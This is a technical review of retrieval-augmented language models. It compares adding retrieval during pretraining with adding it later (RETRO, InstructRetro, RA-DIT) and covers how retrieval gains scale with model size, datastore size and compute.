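If a model will have documents when it answers questions, a developer can probably get most of the benefit by adding retrieval after ordinary pretraining. In 2021, Borgeaud and colleagues added retrieval to finished parametric models, which then predicted text almost as well as RETRO models trained with retrieval from the start. In a 2023 comparison on Natural Questions, pretraining with retrieval raised scores about 1.5 points more than supplying a passage at test time did. Pretraining with retrieval matters more if the developer wants to keep facts out of the weights. Commercial models of 2025 and 2026 get outside facts through search tools and long inputs, neither of which requires retrieval in pretraining.

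### What a fair comparison needs

A decisive experiment would train several models of the same size on the same text, give them the same documents at test time, and vary only the stage at which retrieval is introduced. One model would use retrieval from the first training step, one from the last tenth of pretraining, one from fine-tuning, and one only at test time. The models should also use the same amount of computation, because a model that doesn't process retrieved passages during training could use that computation to train on more ordinary text.

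None of the main studies includes all four models. Many report only how far a model with retrieval throughout beats a closed-book model that never had it. That difference is the sum of two effects:

A − C = (B − C) + (A − B)

Let A be the score of the model pretrained with retrieval, B the score of a model that got retrieval later, and C the closed-book score. Both models with retrieval use the same documents. B − C is the gain from having documents, and A − B is the gain from adding retrieval during pretraining rather than afterwards.

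REALM and Atlas both added a stage of pretraining with retrieval to language models that had already been pretrained. After this stage, REALM scored 7 points higher than ORQA, and Atlas gained 12 points when fine-tuned on 64 examples. These results show that the extra stage is useful, but they don't measure whether retrieval from the beginning of pretraining is better than adding it afterwards.

### RETRO against GPT

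For models trained from scratch, the closest comparison is the 2023 study of matched RETRO and GPT models by Wang and colleagues. The table gives the models' perplexity on held-out text and the compute used to pretrain them.

| Parameters, GPT and RETRO | GPT perplexity | RETRO perplexity | GPT, GPU hours | RETRO, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million and 148 million | 17.76 | 12.99 | 1,240 | 1,560 |
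| 357 million and 410 million | 13.18 | 10.06 | 3,600 | 4,480 |
| 1.3 billion and 1.5 billion | 10.18 | 8.10 | 12,000 | 13,440 |

RETRO's perplexity was 20% to 27% lower than GPT's, and RETRO used 12% to 26% more GPU time. The extra GPU time alone can't explain the improvement, because the middle RETRO model took 4,480 GPU hours to reach a perplexity that GPT reached only with 1.3 billion parameters and 12,000 GPU hours. But GPT had no retrieved documents in this test, so the difference is A − C, and some of it comes from copying overlapping text.

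The advantage was much smaller on nine standard language tasks without fine-tuning. RETRO's average accuracy was 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than GPT's at each of four model sizes. At the largest size, RETRO averaged 60.5% and GPT 60.0%, although RETRO did worse on five of the nine tasks. GPT would have been slightly ahead without HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, on which RETRO scored 56.5% and GPT 50.8%, about the level of guessing.

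Wang and colleagues expected retrieval to help most on two tasks they class as knowledge-intensive. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a short scene, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions. RETRO did better than GPT in six of the eight comparisons on these tasks, by up to 4.9 points. Its writing was also less repetitive, though human raters found hardly any difference in quality. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the largest RETRO model 3.83 for fluency and GPT 3.82.

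GPT's accuracy on HellaSwag fell to about the 25% expected from guessing when the researchers put a passage retrieved for RETRO in front of each question. The smallest model fell from 31.3% to 24.5% and the largest from 72.3% to 24.1%. The researchers suggest that a GPT without suitable training puts too much weight on irrelevant text. The drop is their main evidence that a model has to learn to use retrieval before the test.

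However, this result covers only one task, and all four models fell to about the same level, regardless of how good they had been. The inserted text may simply have disrupted the format of the test. The largest GPT could use a relevant passage without further training. It scored 24.43% on Natural Questions when given a passage from DPR.

RETRO++, a variant of RETRO designed for question answering, scored 25.93% under the same conditions. It reads the best passage in its ordinary input, as GPT does, and the other passages through its encoder. Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses, then raised GPT to 29.75% and RETRO++ to 31.16%. It added more than 5 points to each model's score, while the difference between them stayed at about 1.5 points.

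The difference was larger after fine-tuning on the questions themselves. The table gives exact match in percent for the largest models, GPT with 8.3 billion parameters and RETRO with 9.5 billion.

| Model after fine-tuning | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, closed-book | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT with a retrieved passage | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| RETRO, passages only through its encoder | 40.9 | 59.9 |
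| RETRO++ | 54.1 | 66.7 |

RETRO++ beat the closed-book GPT by 18.0 points on Natural Questions. Giving GPT a passage in fine-tuning accounts for 14.8 of these points (B − C), and pretraining with retrieval accounts for the other 3.2 (A − B). On TriviaQA, the passage accounts for 15.8 points and pretraining with retrieval for 5.8.

Even 3.2 and 5.8 are probably too high, because GPT received only the top passage and RETRO++ received several. Asked who invented the first home video security system, GPT answered "Sanders Associates", an electronics company described in the top passage. RETRO++ correctly answered "Marie Van Brittan Brown", whose name was in the third passage. The zero-shot comparison has the same problem.

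Fusion-in-Decoder is much smaller than RETRO++ and didn't learn to read many passages until fine-tuning. It still came within 2.7 points of RETRO++ on Natural Questions and beat it by 0.9 points on TriviaQA.

The original RETRO design used retrieval throughout pretraining but scored 10 points lower on Natural Questions than GPT with a passage. Moving the best passage from the encoder to the ordinary input raised its score by 13.2 points. How the passage reached the model therefore mattered more in this study than when retrieval was added.

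Wang and colleagues consider pretraining with retrieval promising, given that it takes roughly 25% more compute. Their perplexity results support this view for text prediction, but they did not test a RETRO model with retrieval added only after pretraining.

### Retrofitting a finished model

Borgeaud and colleagues had made that comparison two years earlier with their retrofitted models, in which they trained only the new retrieval components. In the seven-billion-parameter model, these components made up less than 10% of the weights. Training used about 12 billion tokens, 3% of the number used in pretraining.

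The retrofitted models soon overtook the parametric models and came close to RETRO models trained from scratch. Their original weights stayed frozen, so those weights learned nothing from retrieved documents. Briefly training new layers to use the retrieved text is therefore enough to get most of RETRO's gain in text prediction. The experiment measured prediction, which benefits greatly from copying, so it doesn't show that retrofitting would work as well for answering questions.

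Freezing the old weights also lets a developer add retrieval without risking the model's existing abilities. By contrast, a model built around retrieval can be awkward to use. RETRO searches with the previous 64-token chunk, so it can't search when a question is too short to fill one. Wang and colleagues had to pad such questions on the left with filler tokens to complete the first chunk. They also had to choose how often to search during generation, because searching more often finds more relevant passages but takes more computation.

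### InstructRetro: retrieval or extra training?

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *InstructRetro*, added retrieval late in the pretraining of a much larger model. They first trained a GPT model with 43 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens without retrieval. They then attached RETRO's components, which brought the model to 48 billion parameters, and continued pretraining on another 100 billion tokens with retrieval from a datastore of 1.2 trillion tokens.

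Unlike Borgeaud and colleagues, they trained all the weights. In a trial with an 823-million-parameter model, this gave lower perplexity than freezing the old weights.

Training on another 100 billion tokens could improve a model even without retrieval, so Wang and colleagues trained a control, a copy of the 43-billion-parameter GPT that continued training on the same text without retrieved documents. The control's perplexity improved only slightly, while the model with retrieval reached a perplexity comparable to that of GPT models four times its size, so the extra text explains little of the gain.

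Perplexity again favours the model that has neighbours to copy from, but the question-answering tests are fairer. Both models went through the same instruction tuning, with RETRO's encoder switched off because no good neighbours were available for the instruction data. Both then received the same documents in their ordinary input. These were the top five retrieved passages for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and the texts supplied with the questions for the other tests.

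The researchers tested InstructRetro with and without its encoder. Without the encoder, it has the same design and size as the control. The first two rows of the table give exact match, and the others give F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and an accepted answer.

| Test | Control, 43 billion | InstructRetro without encoder, 43 billion | InstructRetro with encoder, 48 billion |
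|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| TriviaQA | 78.1 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.4 | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 72.4 | 77.1 | 76.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.7 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| Quoref | 71.5 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| NarrativeQA | 53.9 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| DROP | 51.8 | 54.8 | 54.6 |

The decoder did slightly better on all eight tests without the encoder, probably because instruction tuning had also left the encoder out. A developer could therefore use the encoder during the last part of pretraining, discard it, and keep an ordinary language model that is better at reading text.

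InstructRetro beat the control by only 1.9 points on Natural Questions and 0.2 on TriviaQA, but by 3.0 to 6.1 points on the six tests that supplied a text. This suggests training with retrieval improved the decoder's reading comprehension more than its knowledge of facts. InstructRetro also did better on questions about two car manuals, raising F1 from 58.2 to 63.5 on one and from 50.9 to 57.5 on the other. It may have improved in other ways too, since it scored 6.70 on a general chat test against the control's 6.44, although it did worse on the coding part.

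The final 100 billion tokens took 31% more computation with retrieval (69,995 GPU hours) than without (53,329). But the control gained little from its extra training, so the 5-point gain on reading tests more likely came from retrieval than from the additional computation.

It is less clear which part of the retrieval stage produced the effect. Wang and colleagues did not train a model with random neighbours in the encoder, or one with the same neighbours in its ordinary input. Practice with related documents might have been enough by itself, since in-context pretraining, Shi and colleagues' method of placing related documents one after another, improved reading comprehension without any special component.

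Adding retrieval late also took little extra compute. The retrieval stage added 2.58% to the GPU hours needed to train the GPT on all 1.2 trillion tokens. Turning the datastore into 19 billion searchable vectors took about 3,054 more GPU hours, or roughly another 0.5%. In the 2023 study, pretraining with retrieval from the start had taken 12% to 26% more compute.

### Other ways to start late

Developers can wait until instruction tuning to add retrieval. RA-DIT, a 65-billion-parameter system from about the same time as InstructRetro, includes retrieved passages in its instruction data and can also train the retriever. It scored 35.2% on Natural Questions and 75.4% on TriviaQA, against 38.9% and 78.3% for InstructRetro. The two systems started from different language models, so these scores don't show which stage is better for adding retrieval. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, given retrieved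 passages only at inference, scored 37.7% on Natural Questions, above the control and 1.2 points below InstructRetro.

Retrieval can also help a finished model when the datastore contains only text from the model's own pretraining data. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports that this raised accuracy on MMLU about as much as a significant increase in pretraining computation. The gain was larger in science, technology and mathematics than in the humanities. Counting changes in either direction, retrieval changed the answers to 28.1% of the questions, while a larger model changed 39.7%. The model evidently does not retain all the useful information in its pretraining text, and retrieval can recover some of it later.

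Keeping facts out of the weights, as LMLM and Co-LMLM try to do, requires adding retrieval during pretraining. A retrofitted model with frozen weights still holds every fact it learned before, so deleting a document from its datastore doesn't remove the fact from the weights. But for general use, Samuel and colleagues prefer to add retrieval later.

### How current systems get outside facts

Without its encoder, InstructRetro is an ordinary decoder with documents in its prompt. Current commercial models can use documents in the same way, and many can also search for them. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 defines tool use as recognising and executing function calls, such as those that search the web or run code. It lists this ability for the Gemini 2.5 models but not for Gemini 1.5.

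A model with a search tool searches by writing a query in a format that other software recognises. That software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model can then answer or use the results to plan another search. Asked when Britain's prime minister was born, it can first find Burnham's name and then look up the date. RETRO instead uses its latest chunk of text as the query, whether or not it needs a fact.

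Developers can teach a model to use retrieval after pretraining. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes pretraining on general-purpose data, followed by post-training on various tasks and tool use. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the steps that led to a good result more likely. The search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested learned this way, though this training did not make their citations more reliable.

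Search has become a major feature of commercial models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists browsing, computer use and software engineering among the model's main strengths.

A user can also put documents directly into the input. RETRO handled sequences of 2,048 tokens, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* documentation both list a limit of one million tokens, enough for several thousand passages of 100 words. Anthropic also reports that on longer tasks, Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and improves its output by using its own notes.

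With a one-million-token input, a user who has a contract or a technical manual may not need a retriever. A long input is much less practical for a large collection. The four billion tokens of Wikipedia in RETRO's datastore would fill that input 4,000 times. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5, so one question with a full input costs about $10, while five retrieved passages of 100 words cost less than one cent. A search tool can find the few relevant documents in a large collection, and a model with a long input can then read them in full.

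These models still need outside documents to stay current. Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, a month before Burnham became prime minister. The model can report the change correctly if a search result or a user supplies it, no matter how its developers trained it to read documents.

The leading laboratories have published little about whether they use retrieval in pretraining. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes diverse, filtered datasets and reinforcement learning for reasoning, and xAI's summary describes general pretraining followed by training on tools. Neither mentions retrieved documents in pretraining. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a sparse mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each token uses only some of the model's weights. The architecture does not indicate how Google DeepMind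 arranged the training text.

These accounts are too brief to rule out retrieval in pretraining, and they don't show whether a laboratory tried it and rejected it. The developers could also have grouped related documents, as in-context pretraining does, without changing the architecture. The public examples from 2026, such as the 400-million-parameter QueryLM, are much smaller than the developers' models.

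## How does the value of retrieval change with model size and training data?

Whether small or large language models gain more from retrieval depends on what researchers measure. RETRO's gain in text prediction stayed roughly constant from 150 million to 7 billion parameters. In a 2026 study of models with up to three billion parameters, retrieval made the correct answer more probable mainly in the smaller models but improved multiple-choice accuracy most in the larger ones. Larger datastores help, though the first documents usually bring most of the benefit. Apart from RETRO and its successors, the models in these studies received documents only at inference.

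### RETRO's constant gain

Borgeaud and colleagues compared RETRO with parametric models at four sizes and found that the improvement did not diminish as the models grew. It was about as large as the improvement from giving the parametric model ten times as many parameters. The improvement was only approximately constant, however. On the Wikipedia articles from September 2021, the gain in bits per byte was about a third smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, although it remained a similar share of the loss.

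Larger models could also use more retrieved text. The RETRO models were trained with two retrieved neighbours per chunk, but at test time the 172-million-parameter model kept improving with up to 10 and the largest with up to 40.

In later versions of RETRO, the gain from retrieval shrank with model size in one experiment but not in another. In the 2023 comparison of RETRO and GPT by Wang and colleagues, the difference in average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) was 0.31 for the smallest pair of models, 0.27 for the next and 0.23 for the pair with about 1.5 billion parameters. The gain shrank by about a quarter as the models grew tenfold. But when Wang and colleagues added retrieval late in pretraining for InstructRetro, the perplexity gap did not shrink between 8 and 48 billion parameters. The gain may decline among small models and then level off, but the two experiments used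 different training text and added retrieval at different stages, so their results aren't directly comparable. Both experiments also measure text prediction, where much of RETRO's gain comes from copying.

RETRO's gain grew with the size of its datastore, but it also depended on what the datastore contained. On the Wikitext103 articles, retrieving from 18 billion tokens, a random 1% of the full datastore, gave a perplexity of 20.33. Retrieving from Wikipedia alone, with only four billion tokens, gave 18.97.

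### Adding more documents

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, tested how larger datastores affect question answering as well as text prediction. They collected 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, and added the three top-ranked passages to the prompts of already trained models from the Pythia, OLMo and Llama families. They then repeated the tests with random samples of the collection, starting at 1%.

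As the datastore grew, perplexity fell steadily and scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA rose, with no obvious levelling off. With a datastore of fewer than 100 billion tokens, Llama 2 7B beat Llama 2 13B without retrieval on both sets of questions. The table gives the 7B model's scores in percent.

| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia from 2018 | Full datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
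| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA, medical exams | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

On Natural Questions, whose answers come from the 2018 Wikipedia, retrieving from Wikipedia alone worked as well as retrieving from the whole collection. A random 10% sample of the collection contains only about 10% of its Wikipedia passages, so performance probably rose with datastore size partly because larger samples included more of Wikipedia.

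More text can also bring in more useless matches. When the question was when the Eagles last won the Super Bowl, the retriever's top result was the fragment "Eagles won the Super Bowl," which matches the question almost perfectly but contains no date. Removing fragments shorter than 13 words improved the results significantly.

How much retrieval helped a weak model depended on the task. On the two sets of factual questions, the one-billion-parameter Pythia with 100 billion tokens to search matched the 12-billion-parameter Pythia without retrieval. Shao and colleagues conclude that models learn to pick simple facts out of a passage early in training. But on MMLU and MedQA, even the largest Pythia scored close to random guessing when it used retrieval, while the OLMo models, which trained on more and better text, consistently improved with it.

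*Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) varied both model size and datastore size, using five Qwen3 models and up to 264 million web documents. The table shows exact-match scores on Natural Questions, in percent.

| Parameters | 22 million documents | 44 million | 264 million | Gain from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.7 | 19.5 | 25.1 | 8.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 23.7 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 7.6 |
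| 4 billion | 28.5 | 32.3 | 34.9 | 6.4 |
| 8 billion | 30.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 32.5 | 34.7 | 37.7 | 5.2 |

Over the whole range of datastore sizes, the smallest model gained most, though the middle models gained more from the first doubling. The researchers conclude that mid-sized models tend to gain most, partly because doubling the datastore let the 4-billion-parameter model overtake the 8-billion one, while the smallest model needed six times as many documents to overtake the next size up. But the smallest model had 7 points to make up and the 4-billion one had less than 2, so this comparison doesn't show which gained more.

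The first 22 million documents helped far more than any later batch. With them, the models answered 16% to 21% of the questions they had missed without retrieval, and the next 22 million added only 3 to 4 points. Ning and colleagues attribute the later gains to the greater chance that some passage contains the answer. The models used a roughly constant share of the available answers as the collection grew.

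### A scaling law for retrieval

Singh and colleagues trained their models from scratch, which gave them more control over what the models had learned. They used the OLMo-2 design at six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then built datastores of up to 20 billion tokens, either from held-out documents or from the models' own training text. At test time, each model received five passages per question on nine benchmarks.

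A scaling law is a formula fitted to results like these that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Singh and colleagues added a term for retrieval:

L = A × n^(−α) + B × d^(−β) + L₀ − C × n^(−δ) × s^(−ζ) × log(1 + η × r)

Here n is the number of parameters, d the number of pretraining tokens and r the number of datastore tokens, all in billions. The quantity s is the number of training tokens per parameter, divided by 10.

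The first three terms give the loss without retrieval. A × n^(−α) shrinks as the model gets larger, B × d^(−β) shrinks as it trains on more text, and L₀ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The last term is the reduction from retrieval, which C scales. Smaller models gain more if δ is positive, and models with less training per parameter gain more if ζ is positive. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the datastore lowers the loss by about the same amount, and η determines how small a datastore can be and still help.

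If δ and ζ were both zero, retrieval would give every model the same gain, much as Borgeaud and colleagues had found. This simpler law had an average error of 7.0% on held-out results, compared with 6.3% for the full law. The full law was better on all nine benchmarks, but only modestly, so a constant gain is a reasonable first approximation.

A small datastore provided most of the gain. With one token per model parameter, the median gain was already 91% of the largest that Singh and colleagues observed. For a model with one billion parameters, that is a billion tokens, about a quarter as much text as Wikipedia. The formula likewise predicts that increasing the datastore from one billion to 20 billion tokens raises the gain by only 22%. In the fits, η reached its upper limit of one million, so the last factor, using natural logarithms, rises only from 13.8 to 16.8.

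This conflicts less with Shao and colleagues' results than it seems. They plot the amount of text on a logarithmic axis, so a score that rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase looks like a straight line, even though each added document helps less than the one before. Passage quality may matter too, since Singh and colleagues found that their passages were often on the right topic but didn't consistently contain the answer. A billion tokens of web text may be enough to cover most topics, but finding a particular fact can take far more.

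### More probable answers or more correct ones?

On Natural Questions, the fitted value of δ is 0.604. If two models have the same datastore and the same number of training tokens per parameter, everything else in the retrieval term cancels out, and the ratio of their gains depends only on size. For models with 233 million and 3 billion parameters it is

(0.233 / 3)^(−0.604) = 12.9^0.604 ≈ 4.7

The law therefore predicts a gain 4.7 times as large for the smaller model. The loss L is the per-character perplexity of the correct answer, not a measure of how often the model answers correctly. With 10 training tokens per parameter and a one-billion-token datastore, the law predicts that retrieval lowers this perplexity by about 0.44 for the smaller model and 0.09 for the larger.

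Some of the difference may come from measuring it in perplexity. Perplexity is an exponential, so the same improvement in log-probability lowers it more when it starts high, as it usually does in a small model. Falls from 3.0 to 2.7 and from 1.5 to 1.35 are both 10%, but the first is twice as large in absolute terms.

On Natural Questions, the share of exactly correct answers hardly changed, so Singh and colleagues could not fit a reliable law to it. They refit the law to the error rate on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and δ and ζ were negative on all six, so larger and more heavily trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval. On five of the six, this was the opposite of the pattern for perplexity.

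On the elementary science questions in ARC-Easy, whether more training data raises or lowers the predicted gain from retrieval depends on the measure. For perplexity, ζ is 0.101, so raising training from 10 to 100 tokens per parameter multiplies the predicted gain by 10^(−0.101), or 0.79. For the error rate, ζ is −0.474, and the same change multiplies the predicted gain by 3.0.

The two measures can disagree because a passage may make wrong answers more probable as well as the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report on the handover raises a small model's probability for "Burnham" from 0.02 to 0.10 and for "Starmer" from 0.10 to 0.20. The correct answer is five times as probable as before, but the model still answers "Starmer". In a larger model, the same report might raise "Burnham" from 0.30 to 0.45 and lower "Starmer" from 0.40 to 0.35. The correct answer is then only 1.5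 times as probable as before, but the model now gives it. Singh and colleagues found that the reversal appeared as soon as they scored the correct answer relative to the other options.

In Ning and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the smallest model gained the most exact-match points from a larger datastore. One possible explanation is that the accuracy gain from retrieval rises and then falls as models get stronger. A very weak model can't turn a relevant passage into a correct answer, as with Pythia on MMLU. A somewhat better one can, and it still has many gaps in its knowledge, whereas a very strong model already knows most of the answers. The models Singh and colleagues trained may mostly be in the range where the gain is still rising. This remains a hypothesis, because no single experiment covers the whole range and the studies used different questions.

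### Retrieving text the model has already trained on

Retrieval can help even when the datastore contains only text the model was trained on. In Singh and colleagues' tests of models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, retrieving documents from the training text gave 72% to 92% of the perplexity reduction that retrieving held-out documents gave. The advantage of held-out documents was largest in lightly trained models and mostly disappeared as training increased.

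This does not mean that new information has little value, because held-out web pages come from the same collection as the training text and often contain the same facts. The benchmarks also don't cover events after training, and rereading old pages would not teach a model that Burnham had replaced Starmer.

*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) extends the comparison to models with up to 77.8 billion parameters. The smallest model scored 48.7% on MMLU without retrieval, 58.6% when it could search exactly the text it had trained on, and 60.6% with the full datastore. Searching its own training text therefore gave 83% of the full gain, which is within the range from Singh and colleagues even though the measure here is accuracy. Removing passages that shared long runs of words with the test questions made little difference on MMLU.

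The researchers express the gain as a compute multiplier, meaning how much more pretraining computation a model would need to reach the same score without retrieval. They first fitted a curve to the scores of their five models without retrieval:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + exp(−0.7968 × (log₁₀ x − log₁₀(2.48 × 10²²))))

where x is the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining and 0.25 is the score from guessing. The smallest model used 5.64 × 10²¹ operations. The curve reaches its score with retrieval, 60.6%, at 2.98 × 10²², which gives a multiplier of 5.3.

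| Parameters | MMLU alone (%) | MMLU with retrieval (%) | Published multiplier | Multiplier with both scores placed on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The published multipliers rise at first and then fall, and the researchers take the rise as a sign that retrieval benefits from a better base model. But the curve fits the five models only roughly. Without retrieval, the smallest model scored 48.7% against 50.9% on the curve, and the next scored 60.2% against 57.9%. The last column corrects for this by comparing the points on the curve that match each model's scores with and without retrieval. The early rise then disappears, and the multiplier settles at about four. With only five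 models, neither set of multipliers is precise.

These models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so their pretraining computation grew with the square of their size. Four times the computation therefore means a model twice as large, trained on twice as much text. This doubling in size is much less than the tenfold increase in parameters that Borgeaud and colleagues reported for text prediction.

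The study also shows that the contents of the datastore matter. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.1% with one public copy of Wikipedia from June 2025. It scored 69.0% with another copy from the same month that kept more of the tables and information boxes. Adding all the other sources, over 50 times as much text, raised the second score by less than 5 points.

### What remains unknown about pretraining with retrieval

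Singh, Shao, Ning and their colleagues, and the researchers who estimated the compute multiplier, all used models pretrained without retrieval. Their curves show how much retrieval helps a model that has already stored what it could in its weights. The curves might differ for a model pretrained with retrieval.

Small models might turn retrieved passages into correct answers sooner if they practised doing so throughout pretraining, which could weaken or reverse Singh and colleagues' result for accuracy. A model that stored fewer facts might also gain more from searching text it had already trained on. But the extra computation for reading passages may matter most for models still learning grammar and basic reasoning.

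The existing results don't settle these points. RETRO and InstructRetro include curves for text prediction, but they don't show how the gain in accuracy changes with size when every model has the same documents. Atlas's lead over T5 on MMLU showed no steady trend with size, but T5 had no documents. Repeating Singh and colleagues' experiment with a second set of models that received passages during pretraining would give a direct answer.

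### Storage and the cost of each question

Shao and colleagues estimate the computation for pretraining and for building a datastore as

pretraining = 6 × model parameters × training tokens

datastore = 2 × retriever parameters × datastore tokens

Pretraining takes more computation per parameter for each token than encoding does, because it also has to compute the changes to the weights. The retriever had 177 million parameters, so encoding 1.4 trillion tokens took about as much computation as training a one-billion-parameter model on 83 billion tokens. With encoding included in the total, models with retrieval did better than models without it for the same amount of computation.

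The result depends on the retriever, which had eight billion parameters in Singh and colleagues' study. Building the largest datastore took about 12 times as much computation as training the model for their 30-million-parameter model, and about a quarter as much as training for their three-billion-parameter model.

Storage is now less of an obstacle than it was for RETRO, whose full datastore took about 53 bytes per token. For a 20-billion-token datastore, Singh and colleagues needed about 4 gigabytes for the index and up to 80 gigabytes for the text, or roughly 4 bytes per token in total. They stored one vector per 900-token passage, compared with one per 64 tokens in RETRO, and compressed each vector to 128 bytes.

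Searching takes little computation. Ning and colleagues estimate about 7 million operations to search 22 million documents, compared with 1.7 trillion for their smallest model to read the prompt and write an answer. But the prompt includes the retrieved passages, so retrieval also accounts for much of the 1.7 trillion.

For Singh and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model, encoding a 128-token question for the search and reading five passages takes about 30 trillion operations. About 45 million such questions take as much computation as pretraining. A model twice as large could read the question without passages using about 1.5 trillion operations. It would need more computation for each word it wrote, but by this rough count it would use less in total for answers of up to about 5,000 tokens. Retrieval can therefore reduce the computation needed for training but increase the computation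 needed for every answer. Shao and colleagues left the best balance between training and answering to future work.

RETRO's small encoder, with about 19 million parameters, reduces the computation needed to read retrieved text, and Borgeaud and colleagues describe the computation added by retrieval as negligible compared with generating text. InstructRetro's search of 19 billion chunks took an average of 4 milliseconds per chunk of text on one server. RETRO++, the variant for question answering, saves less computation because the whole model has to process a retrieved passage in its ordinary input.
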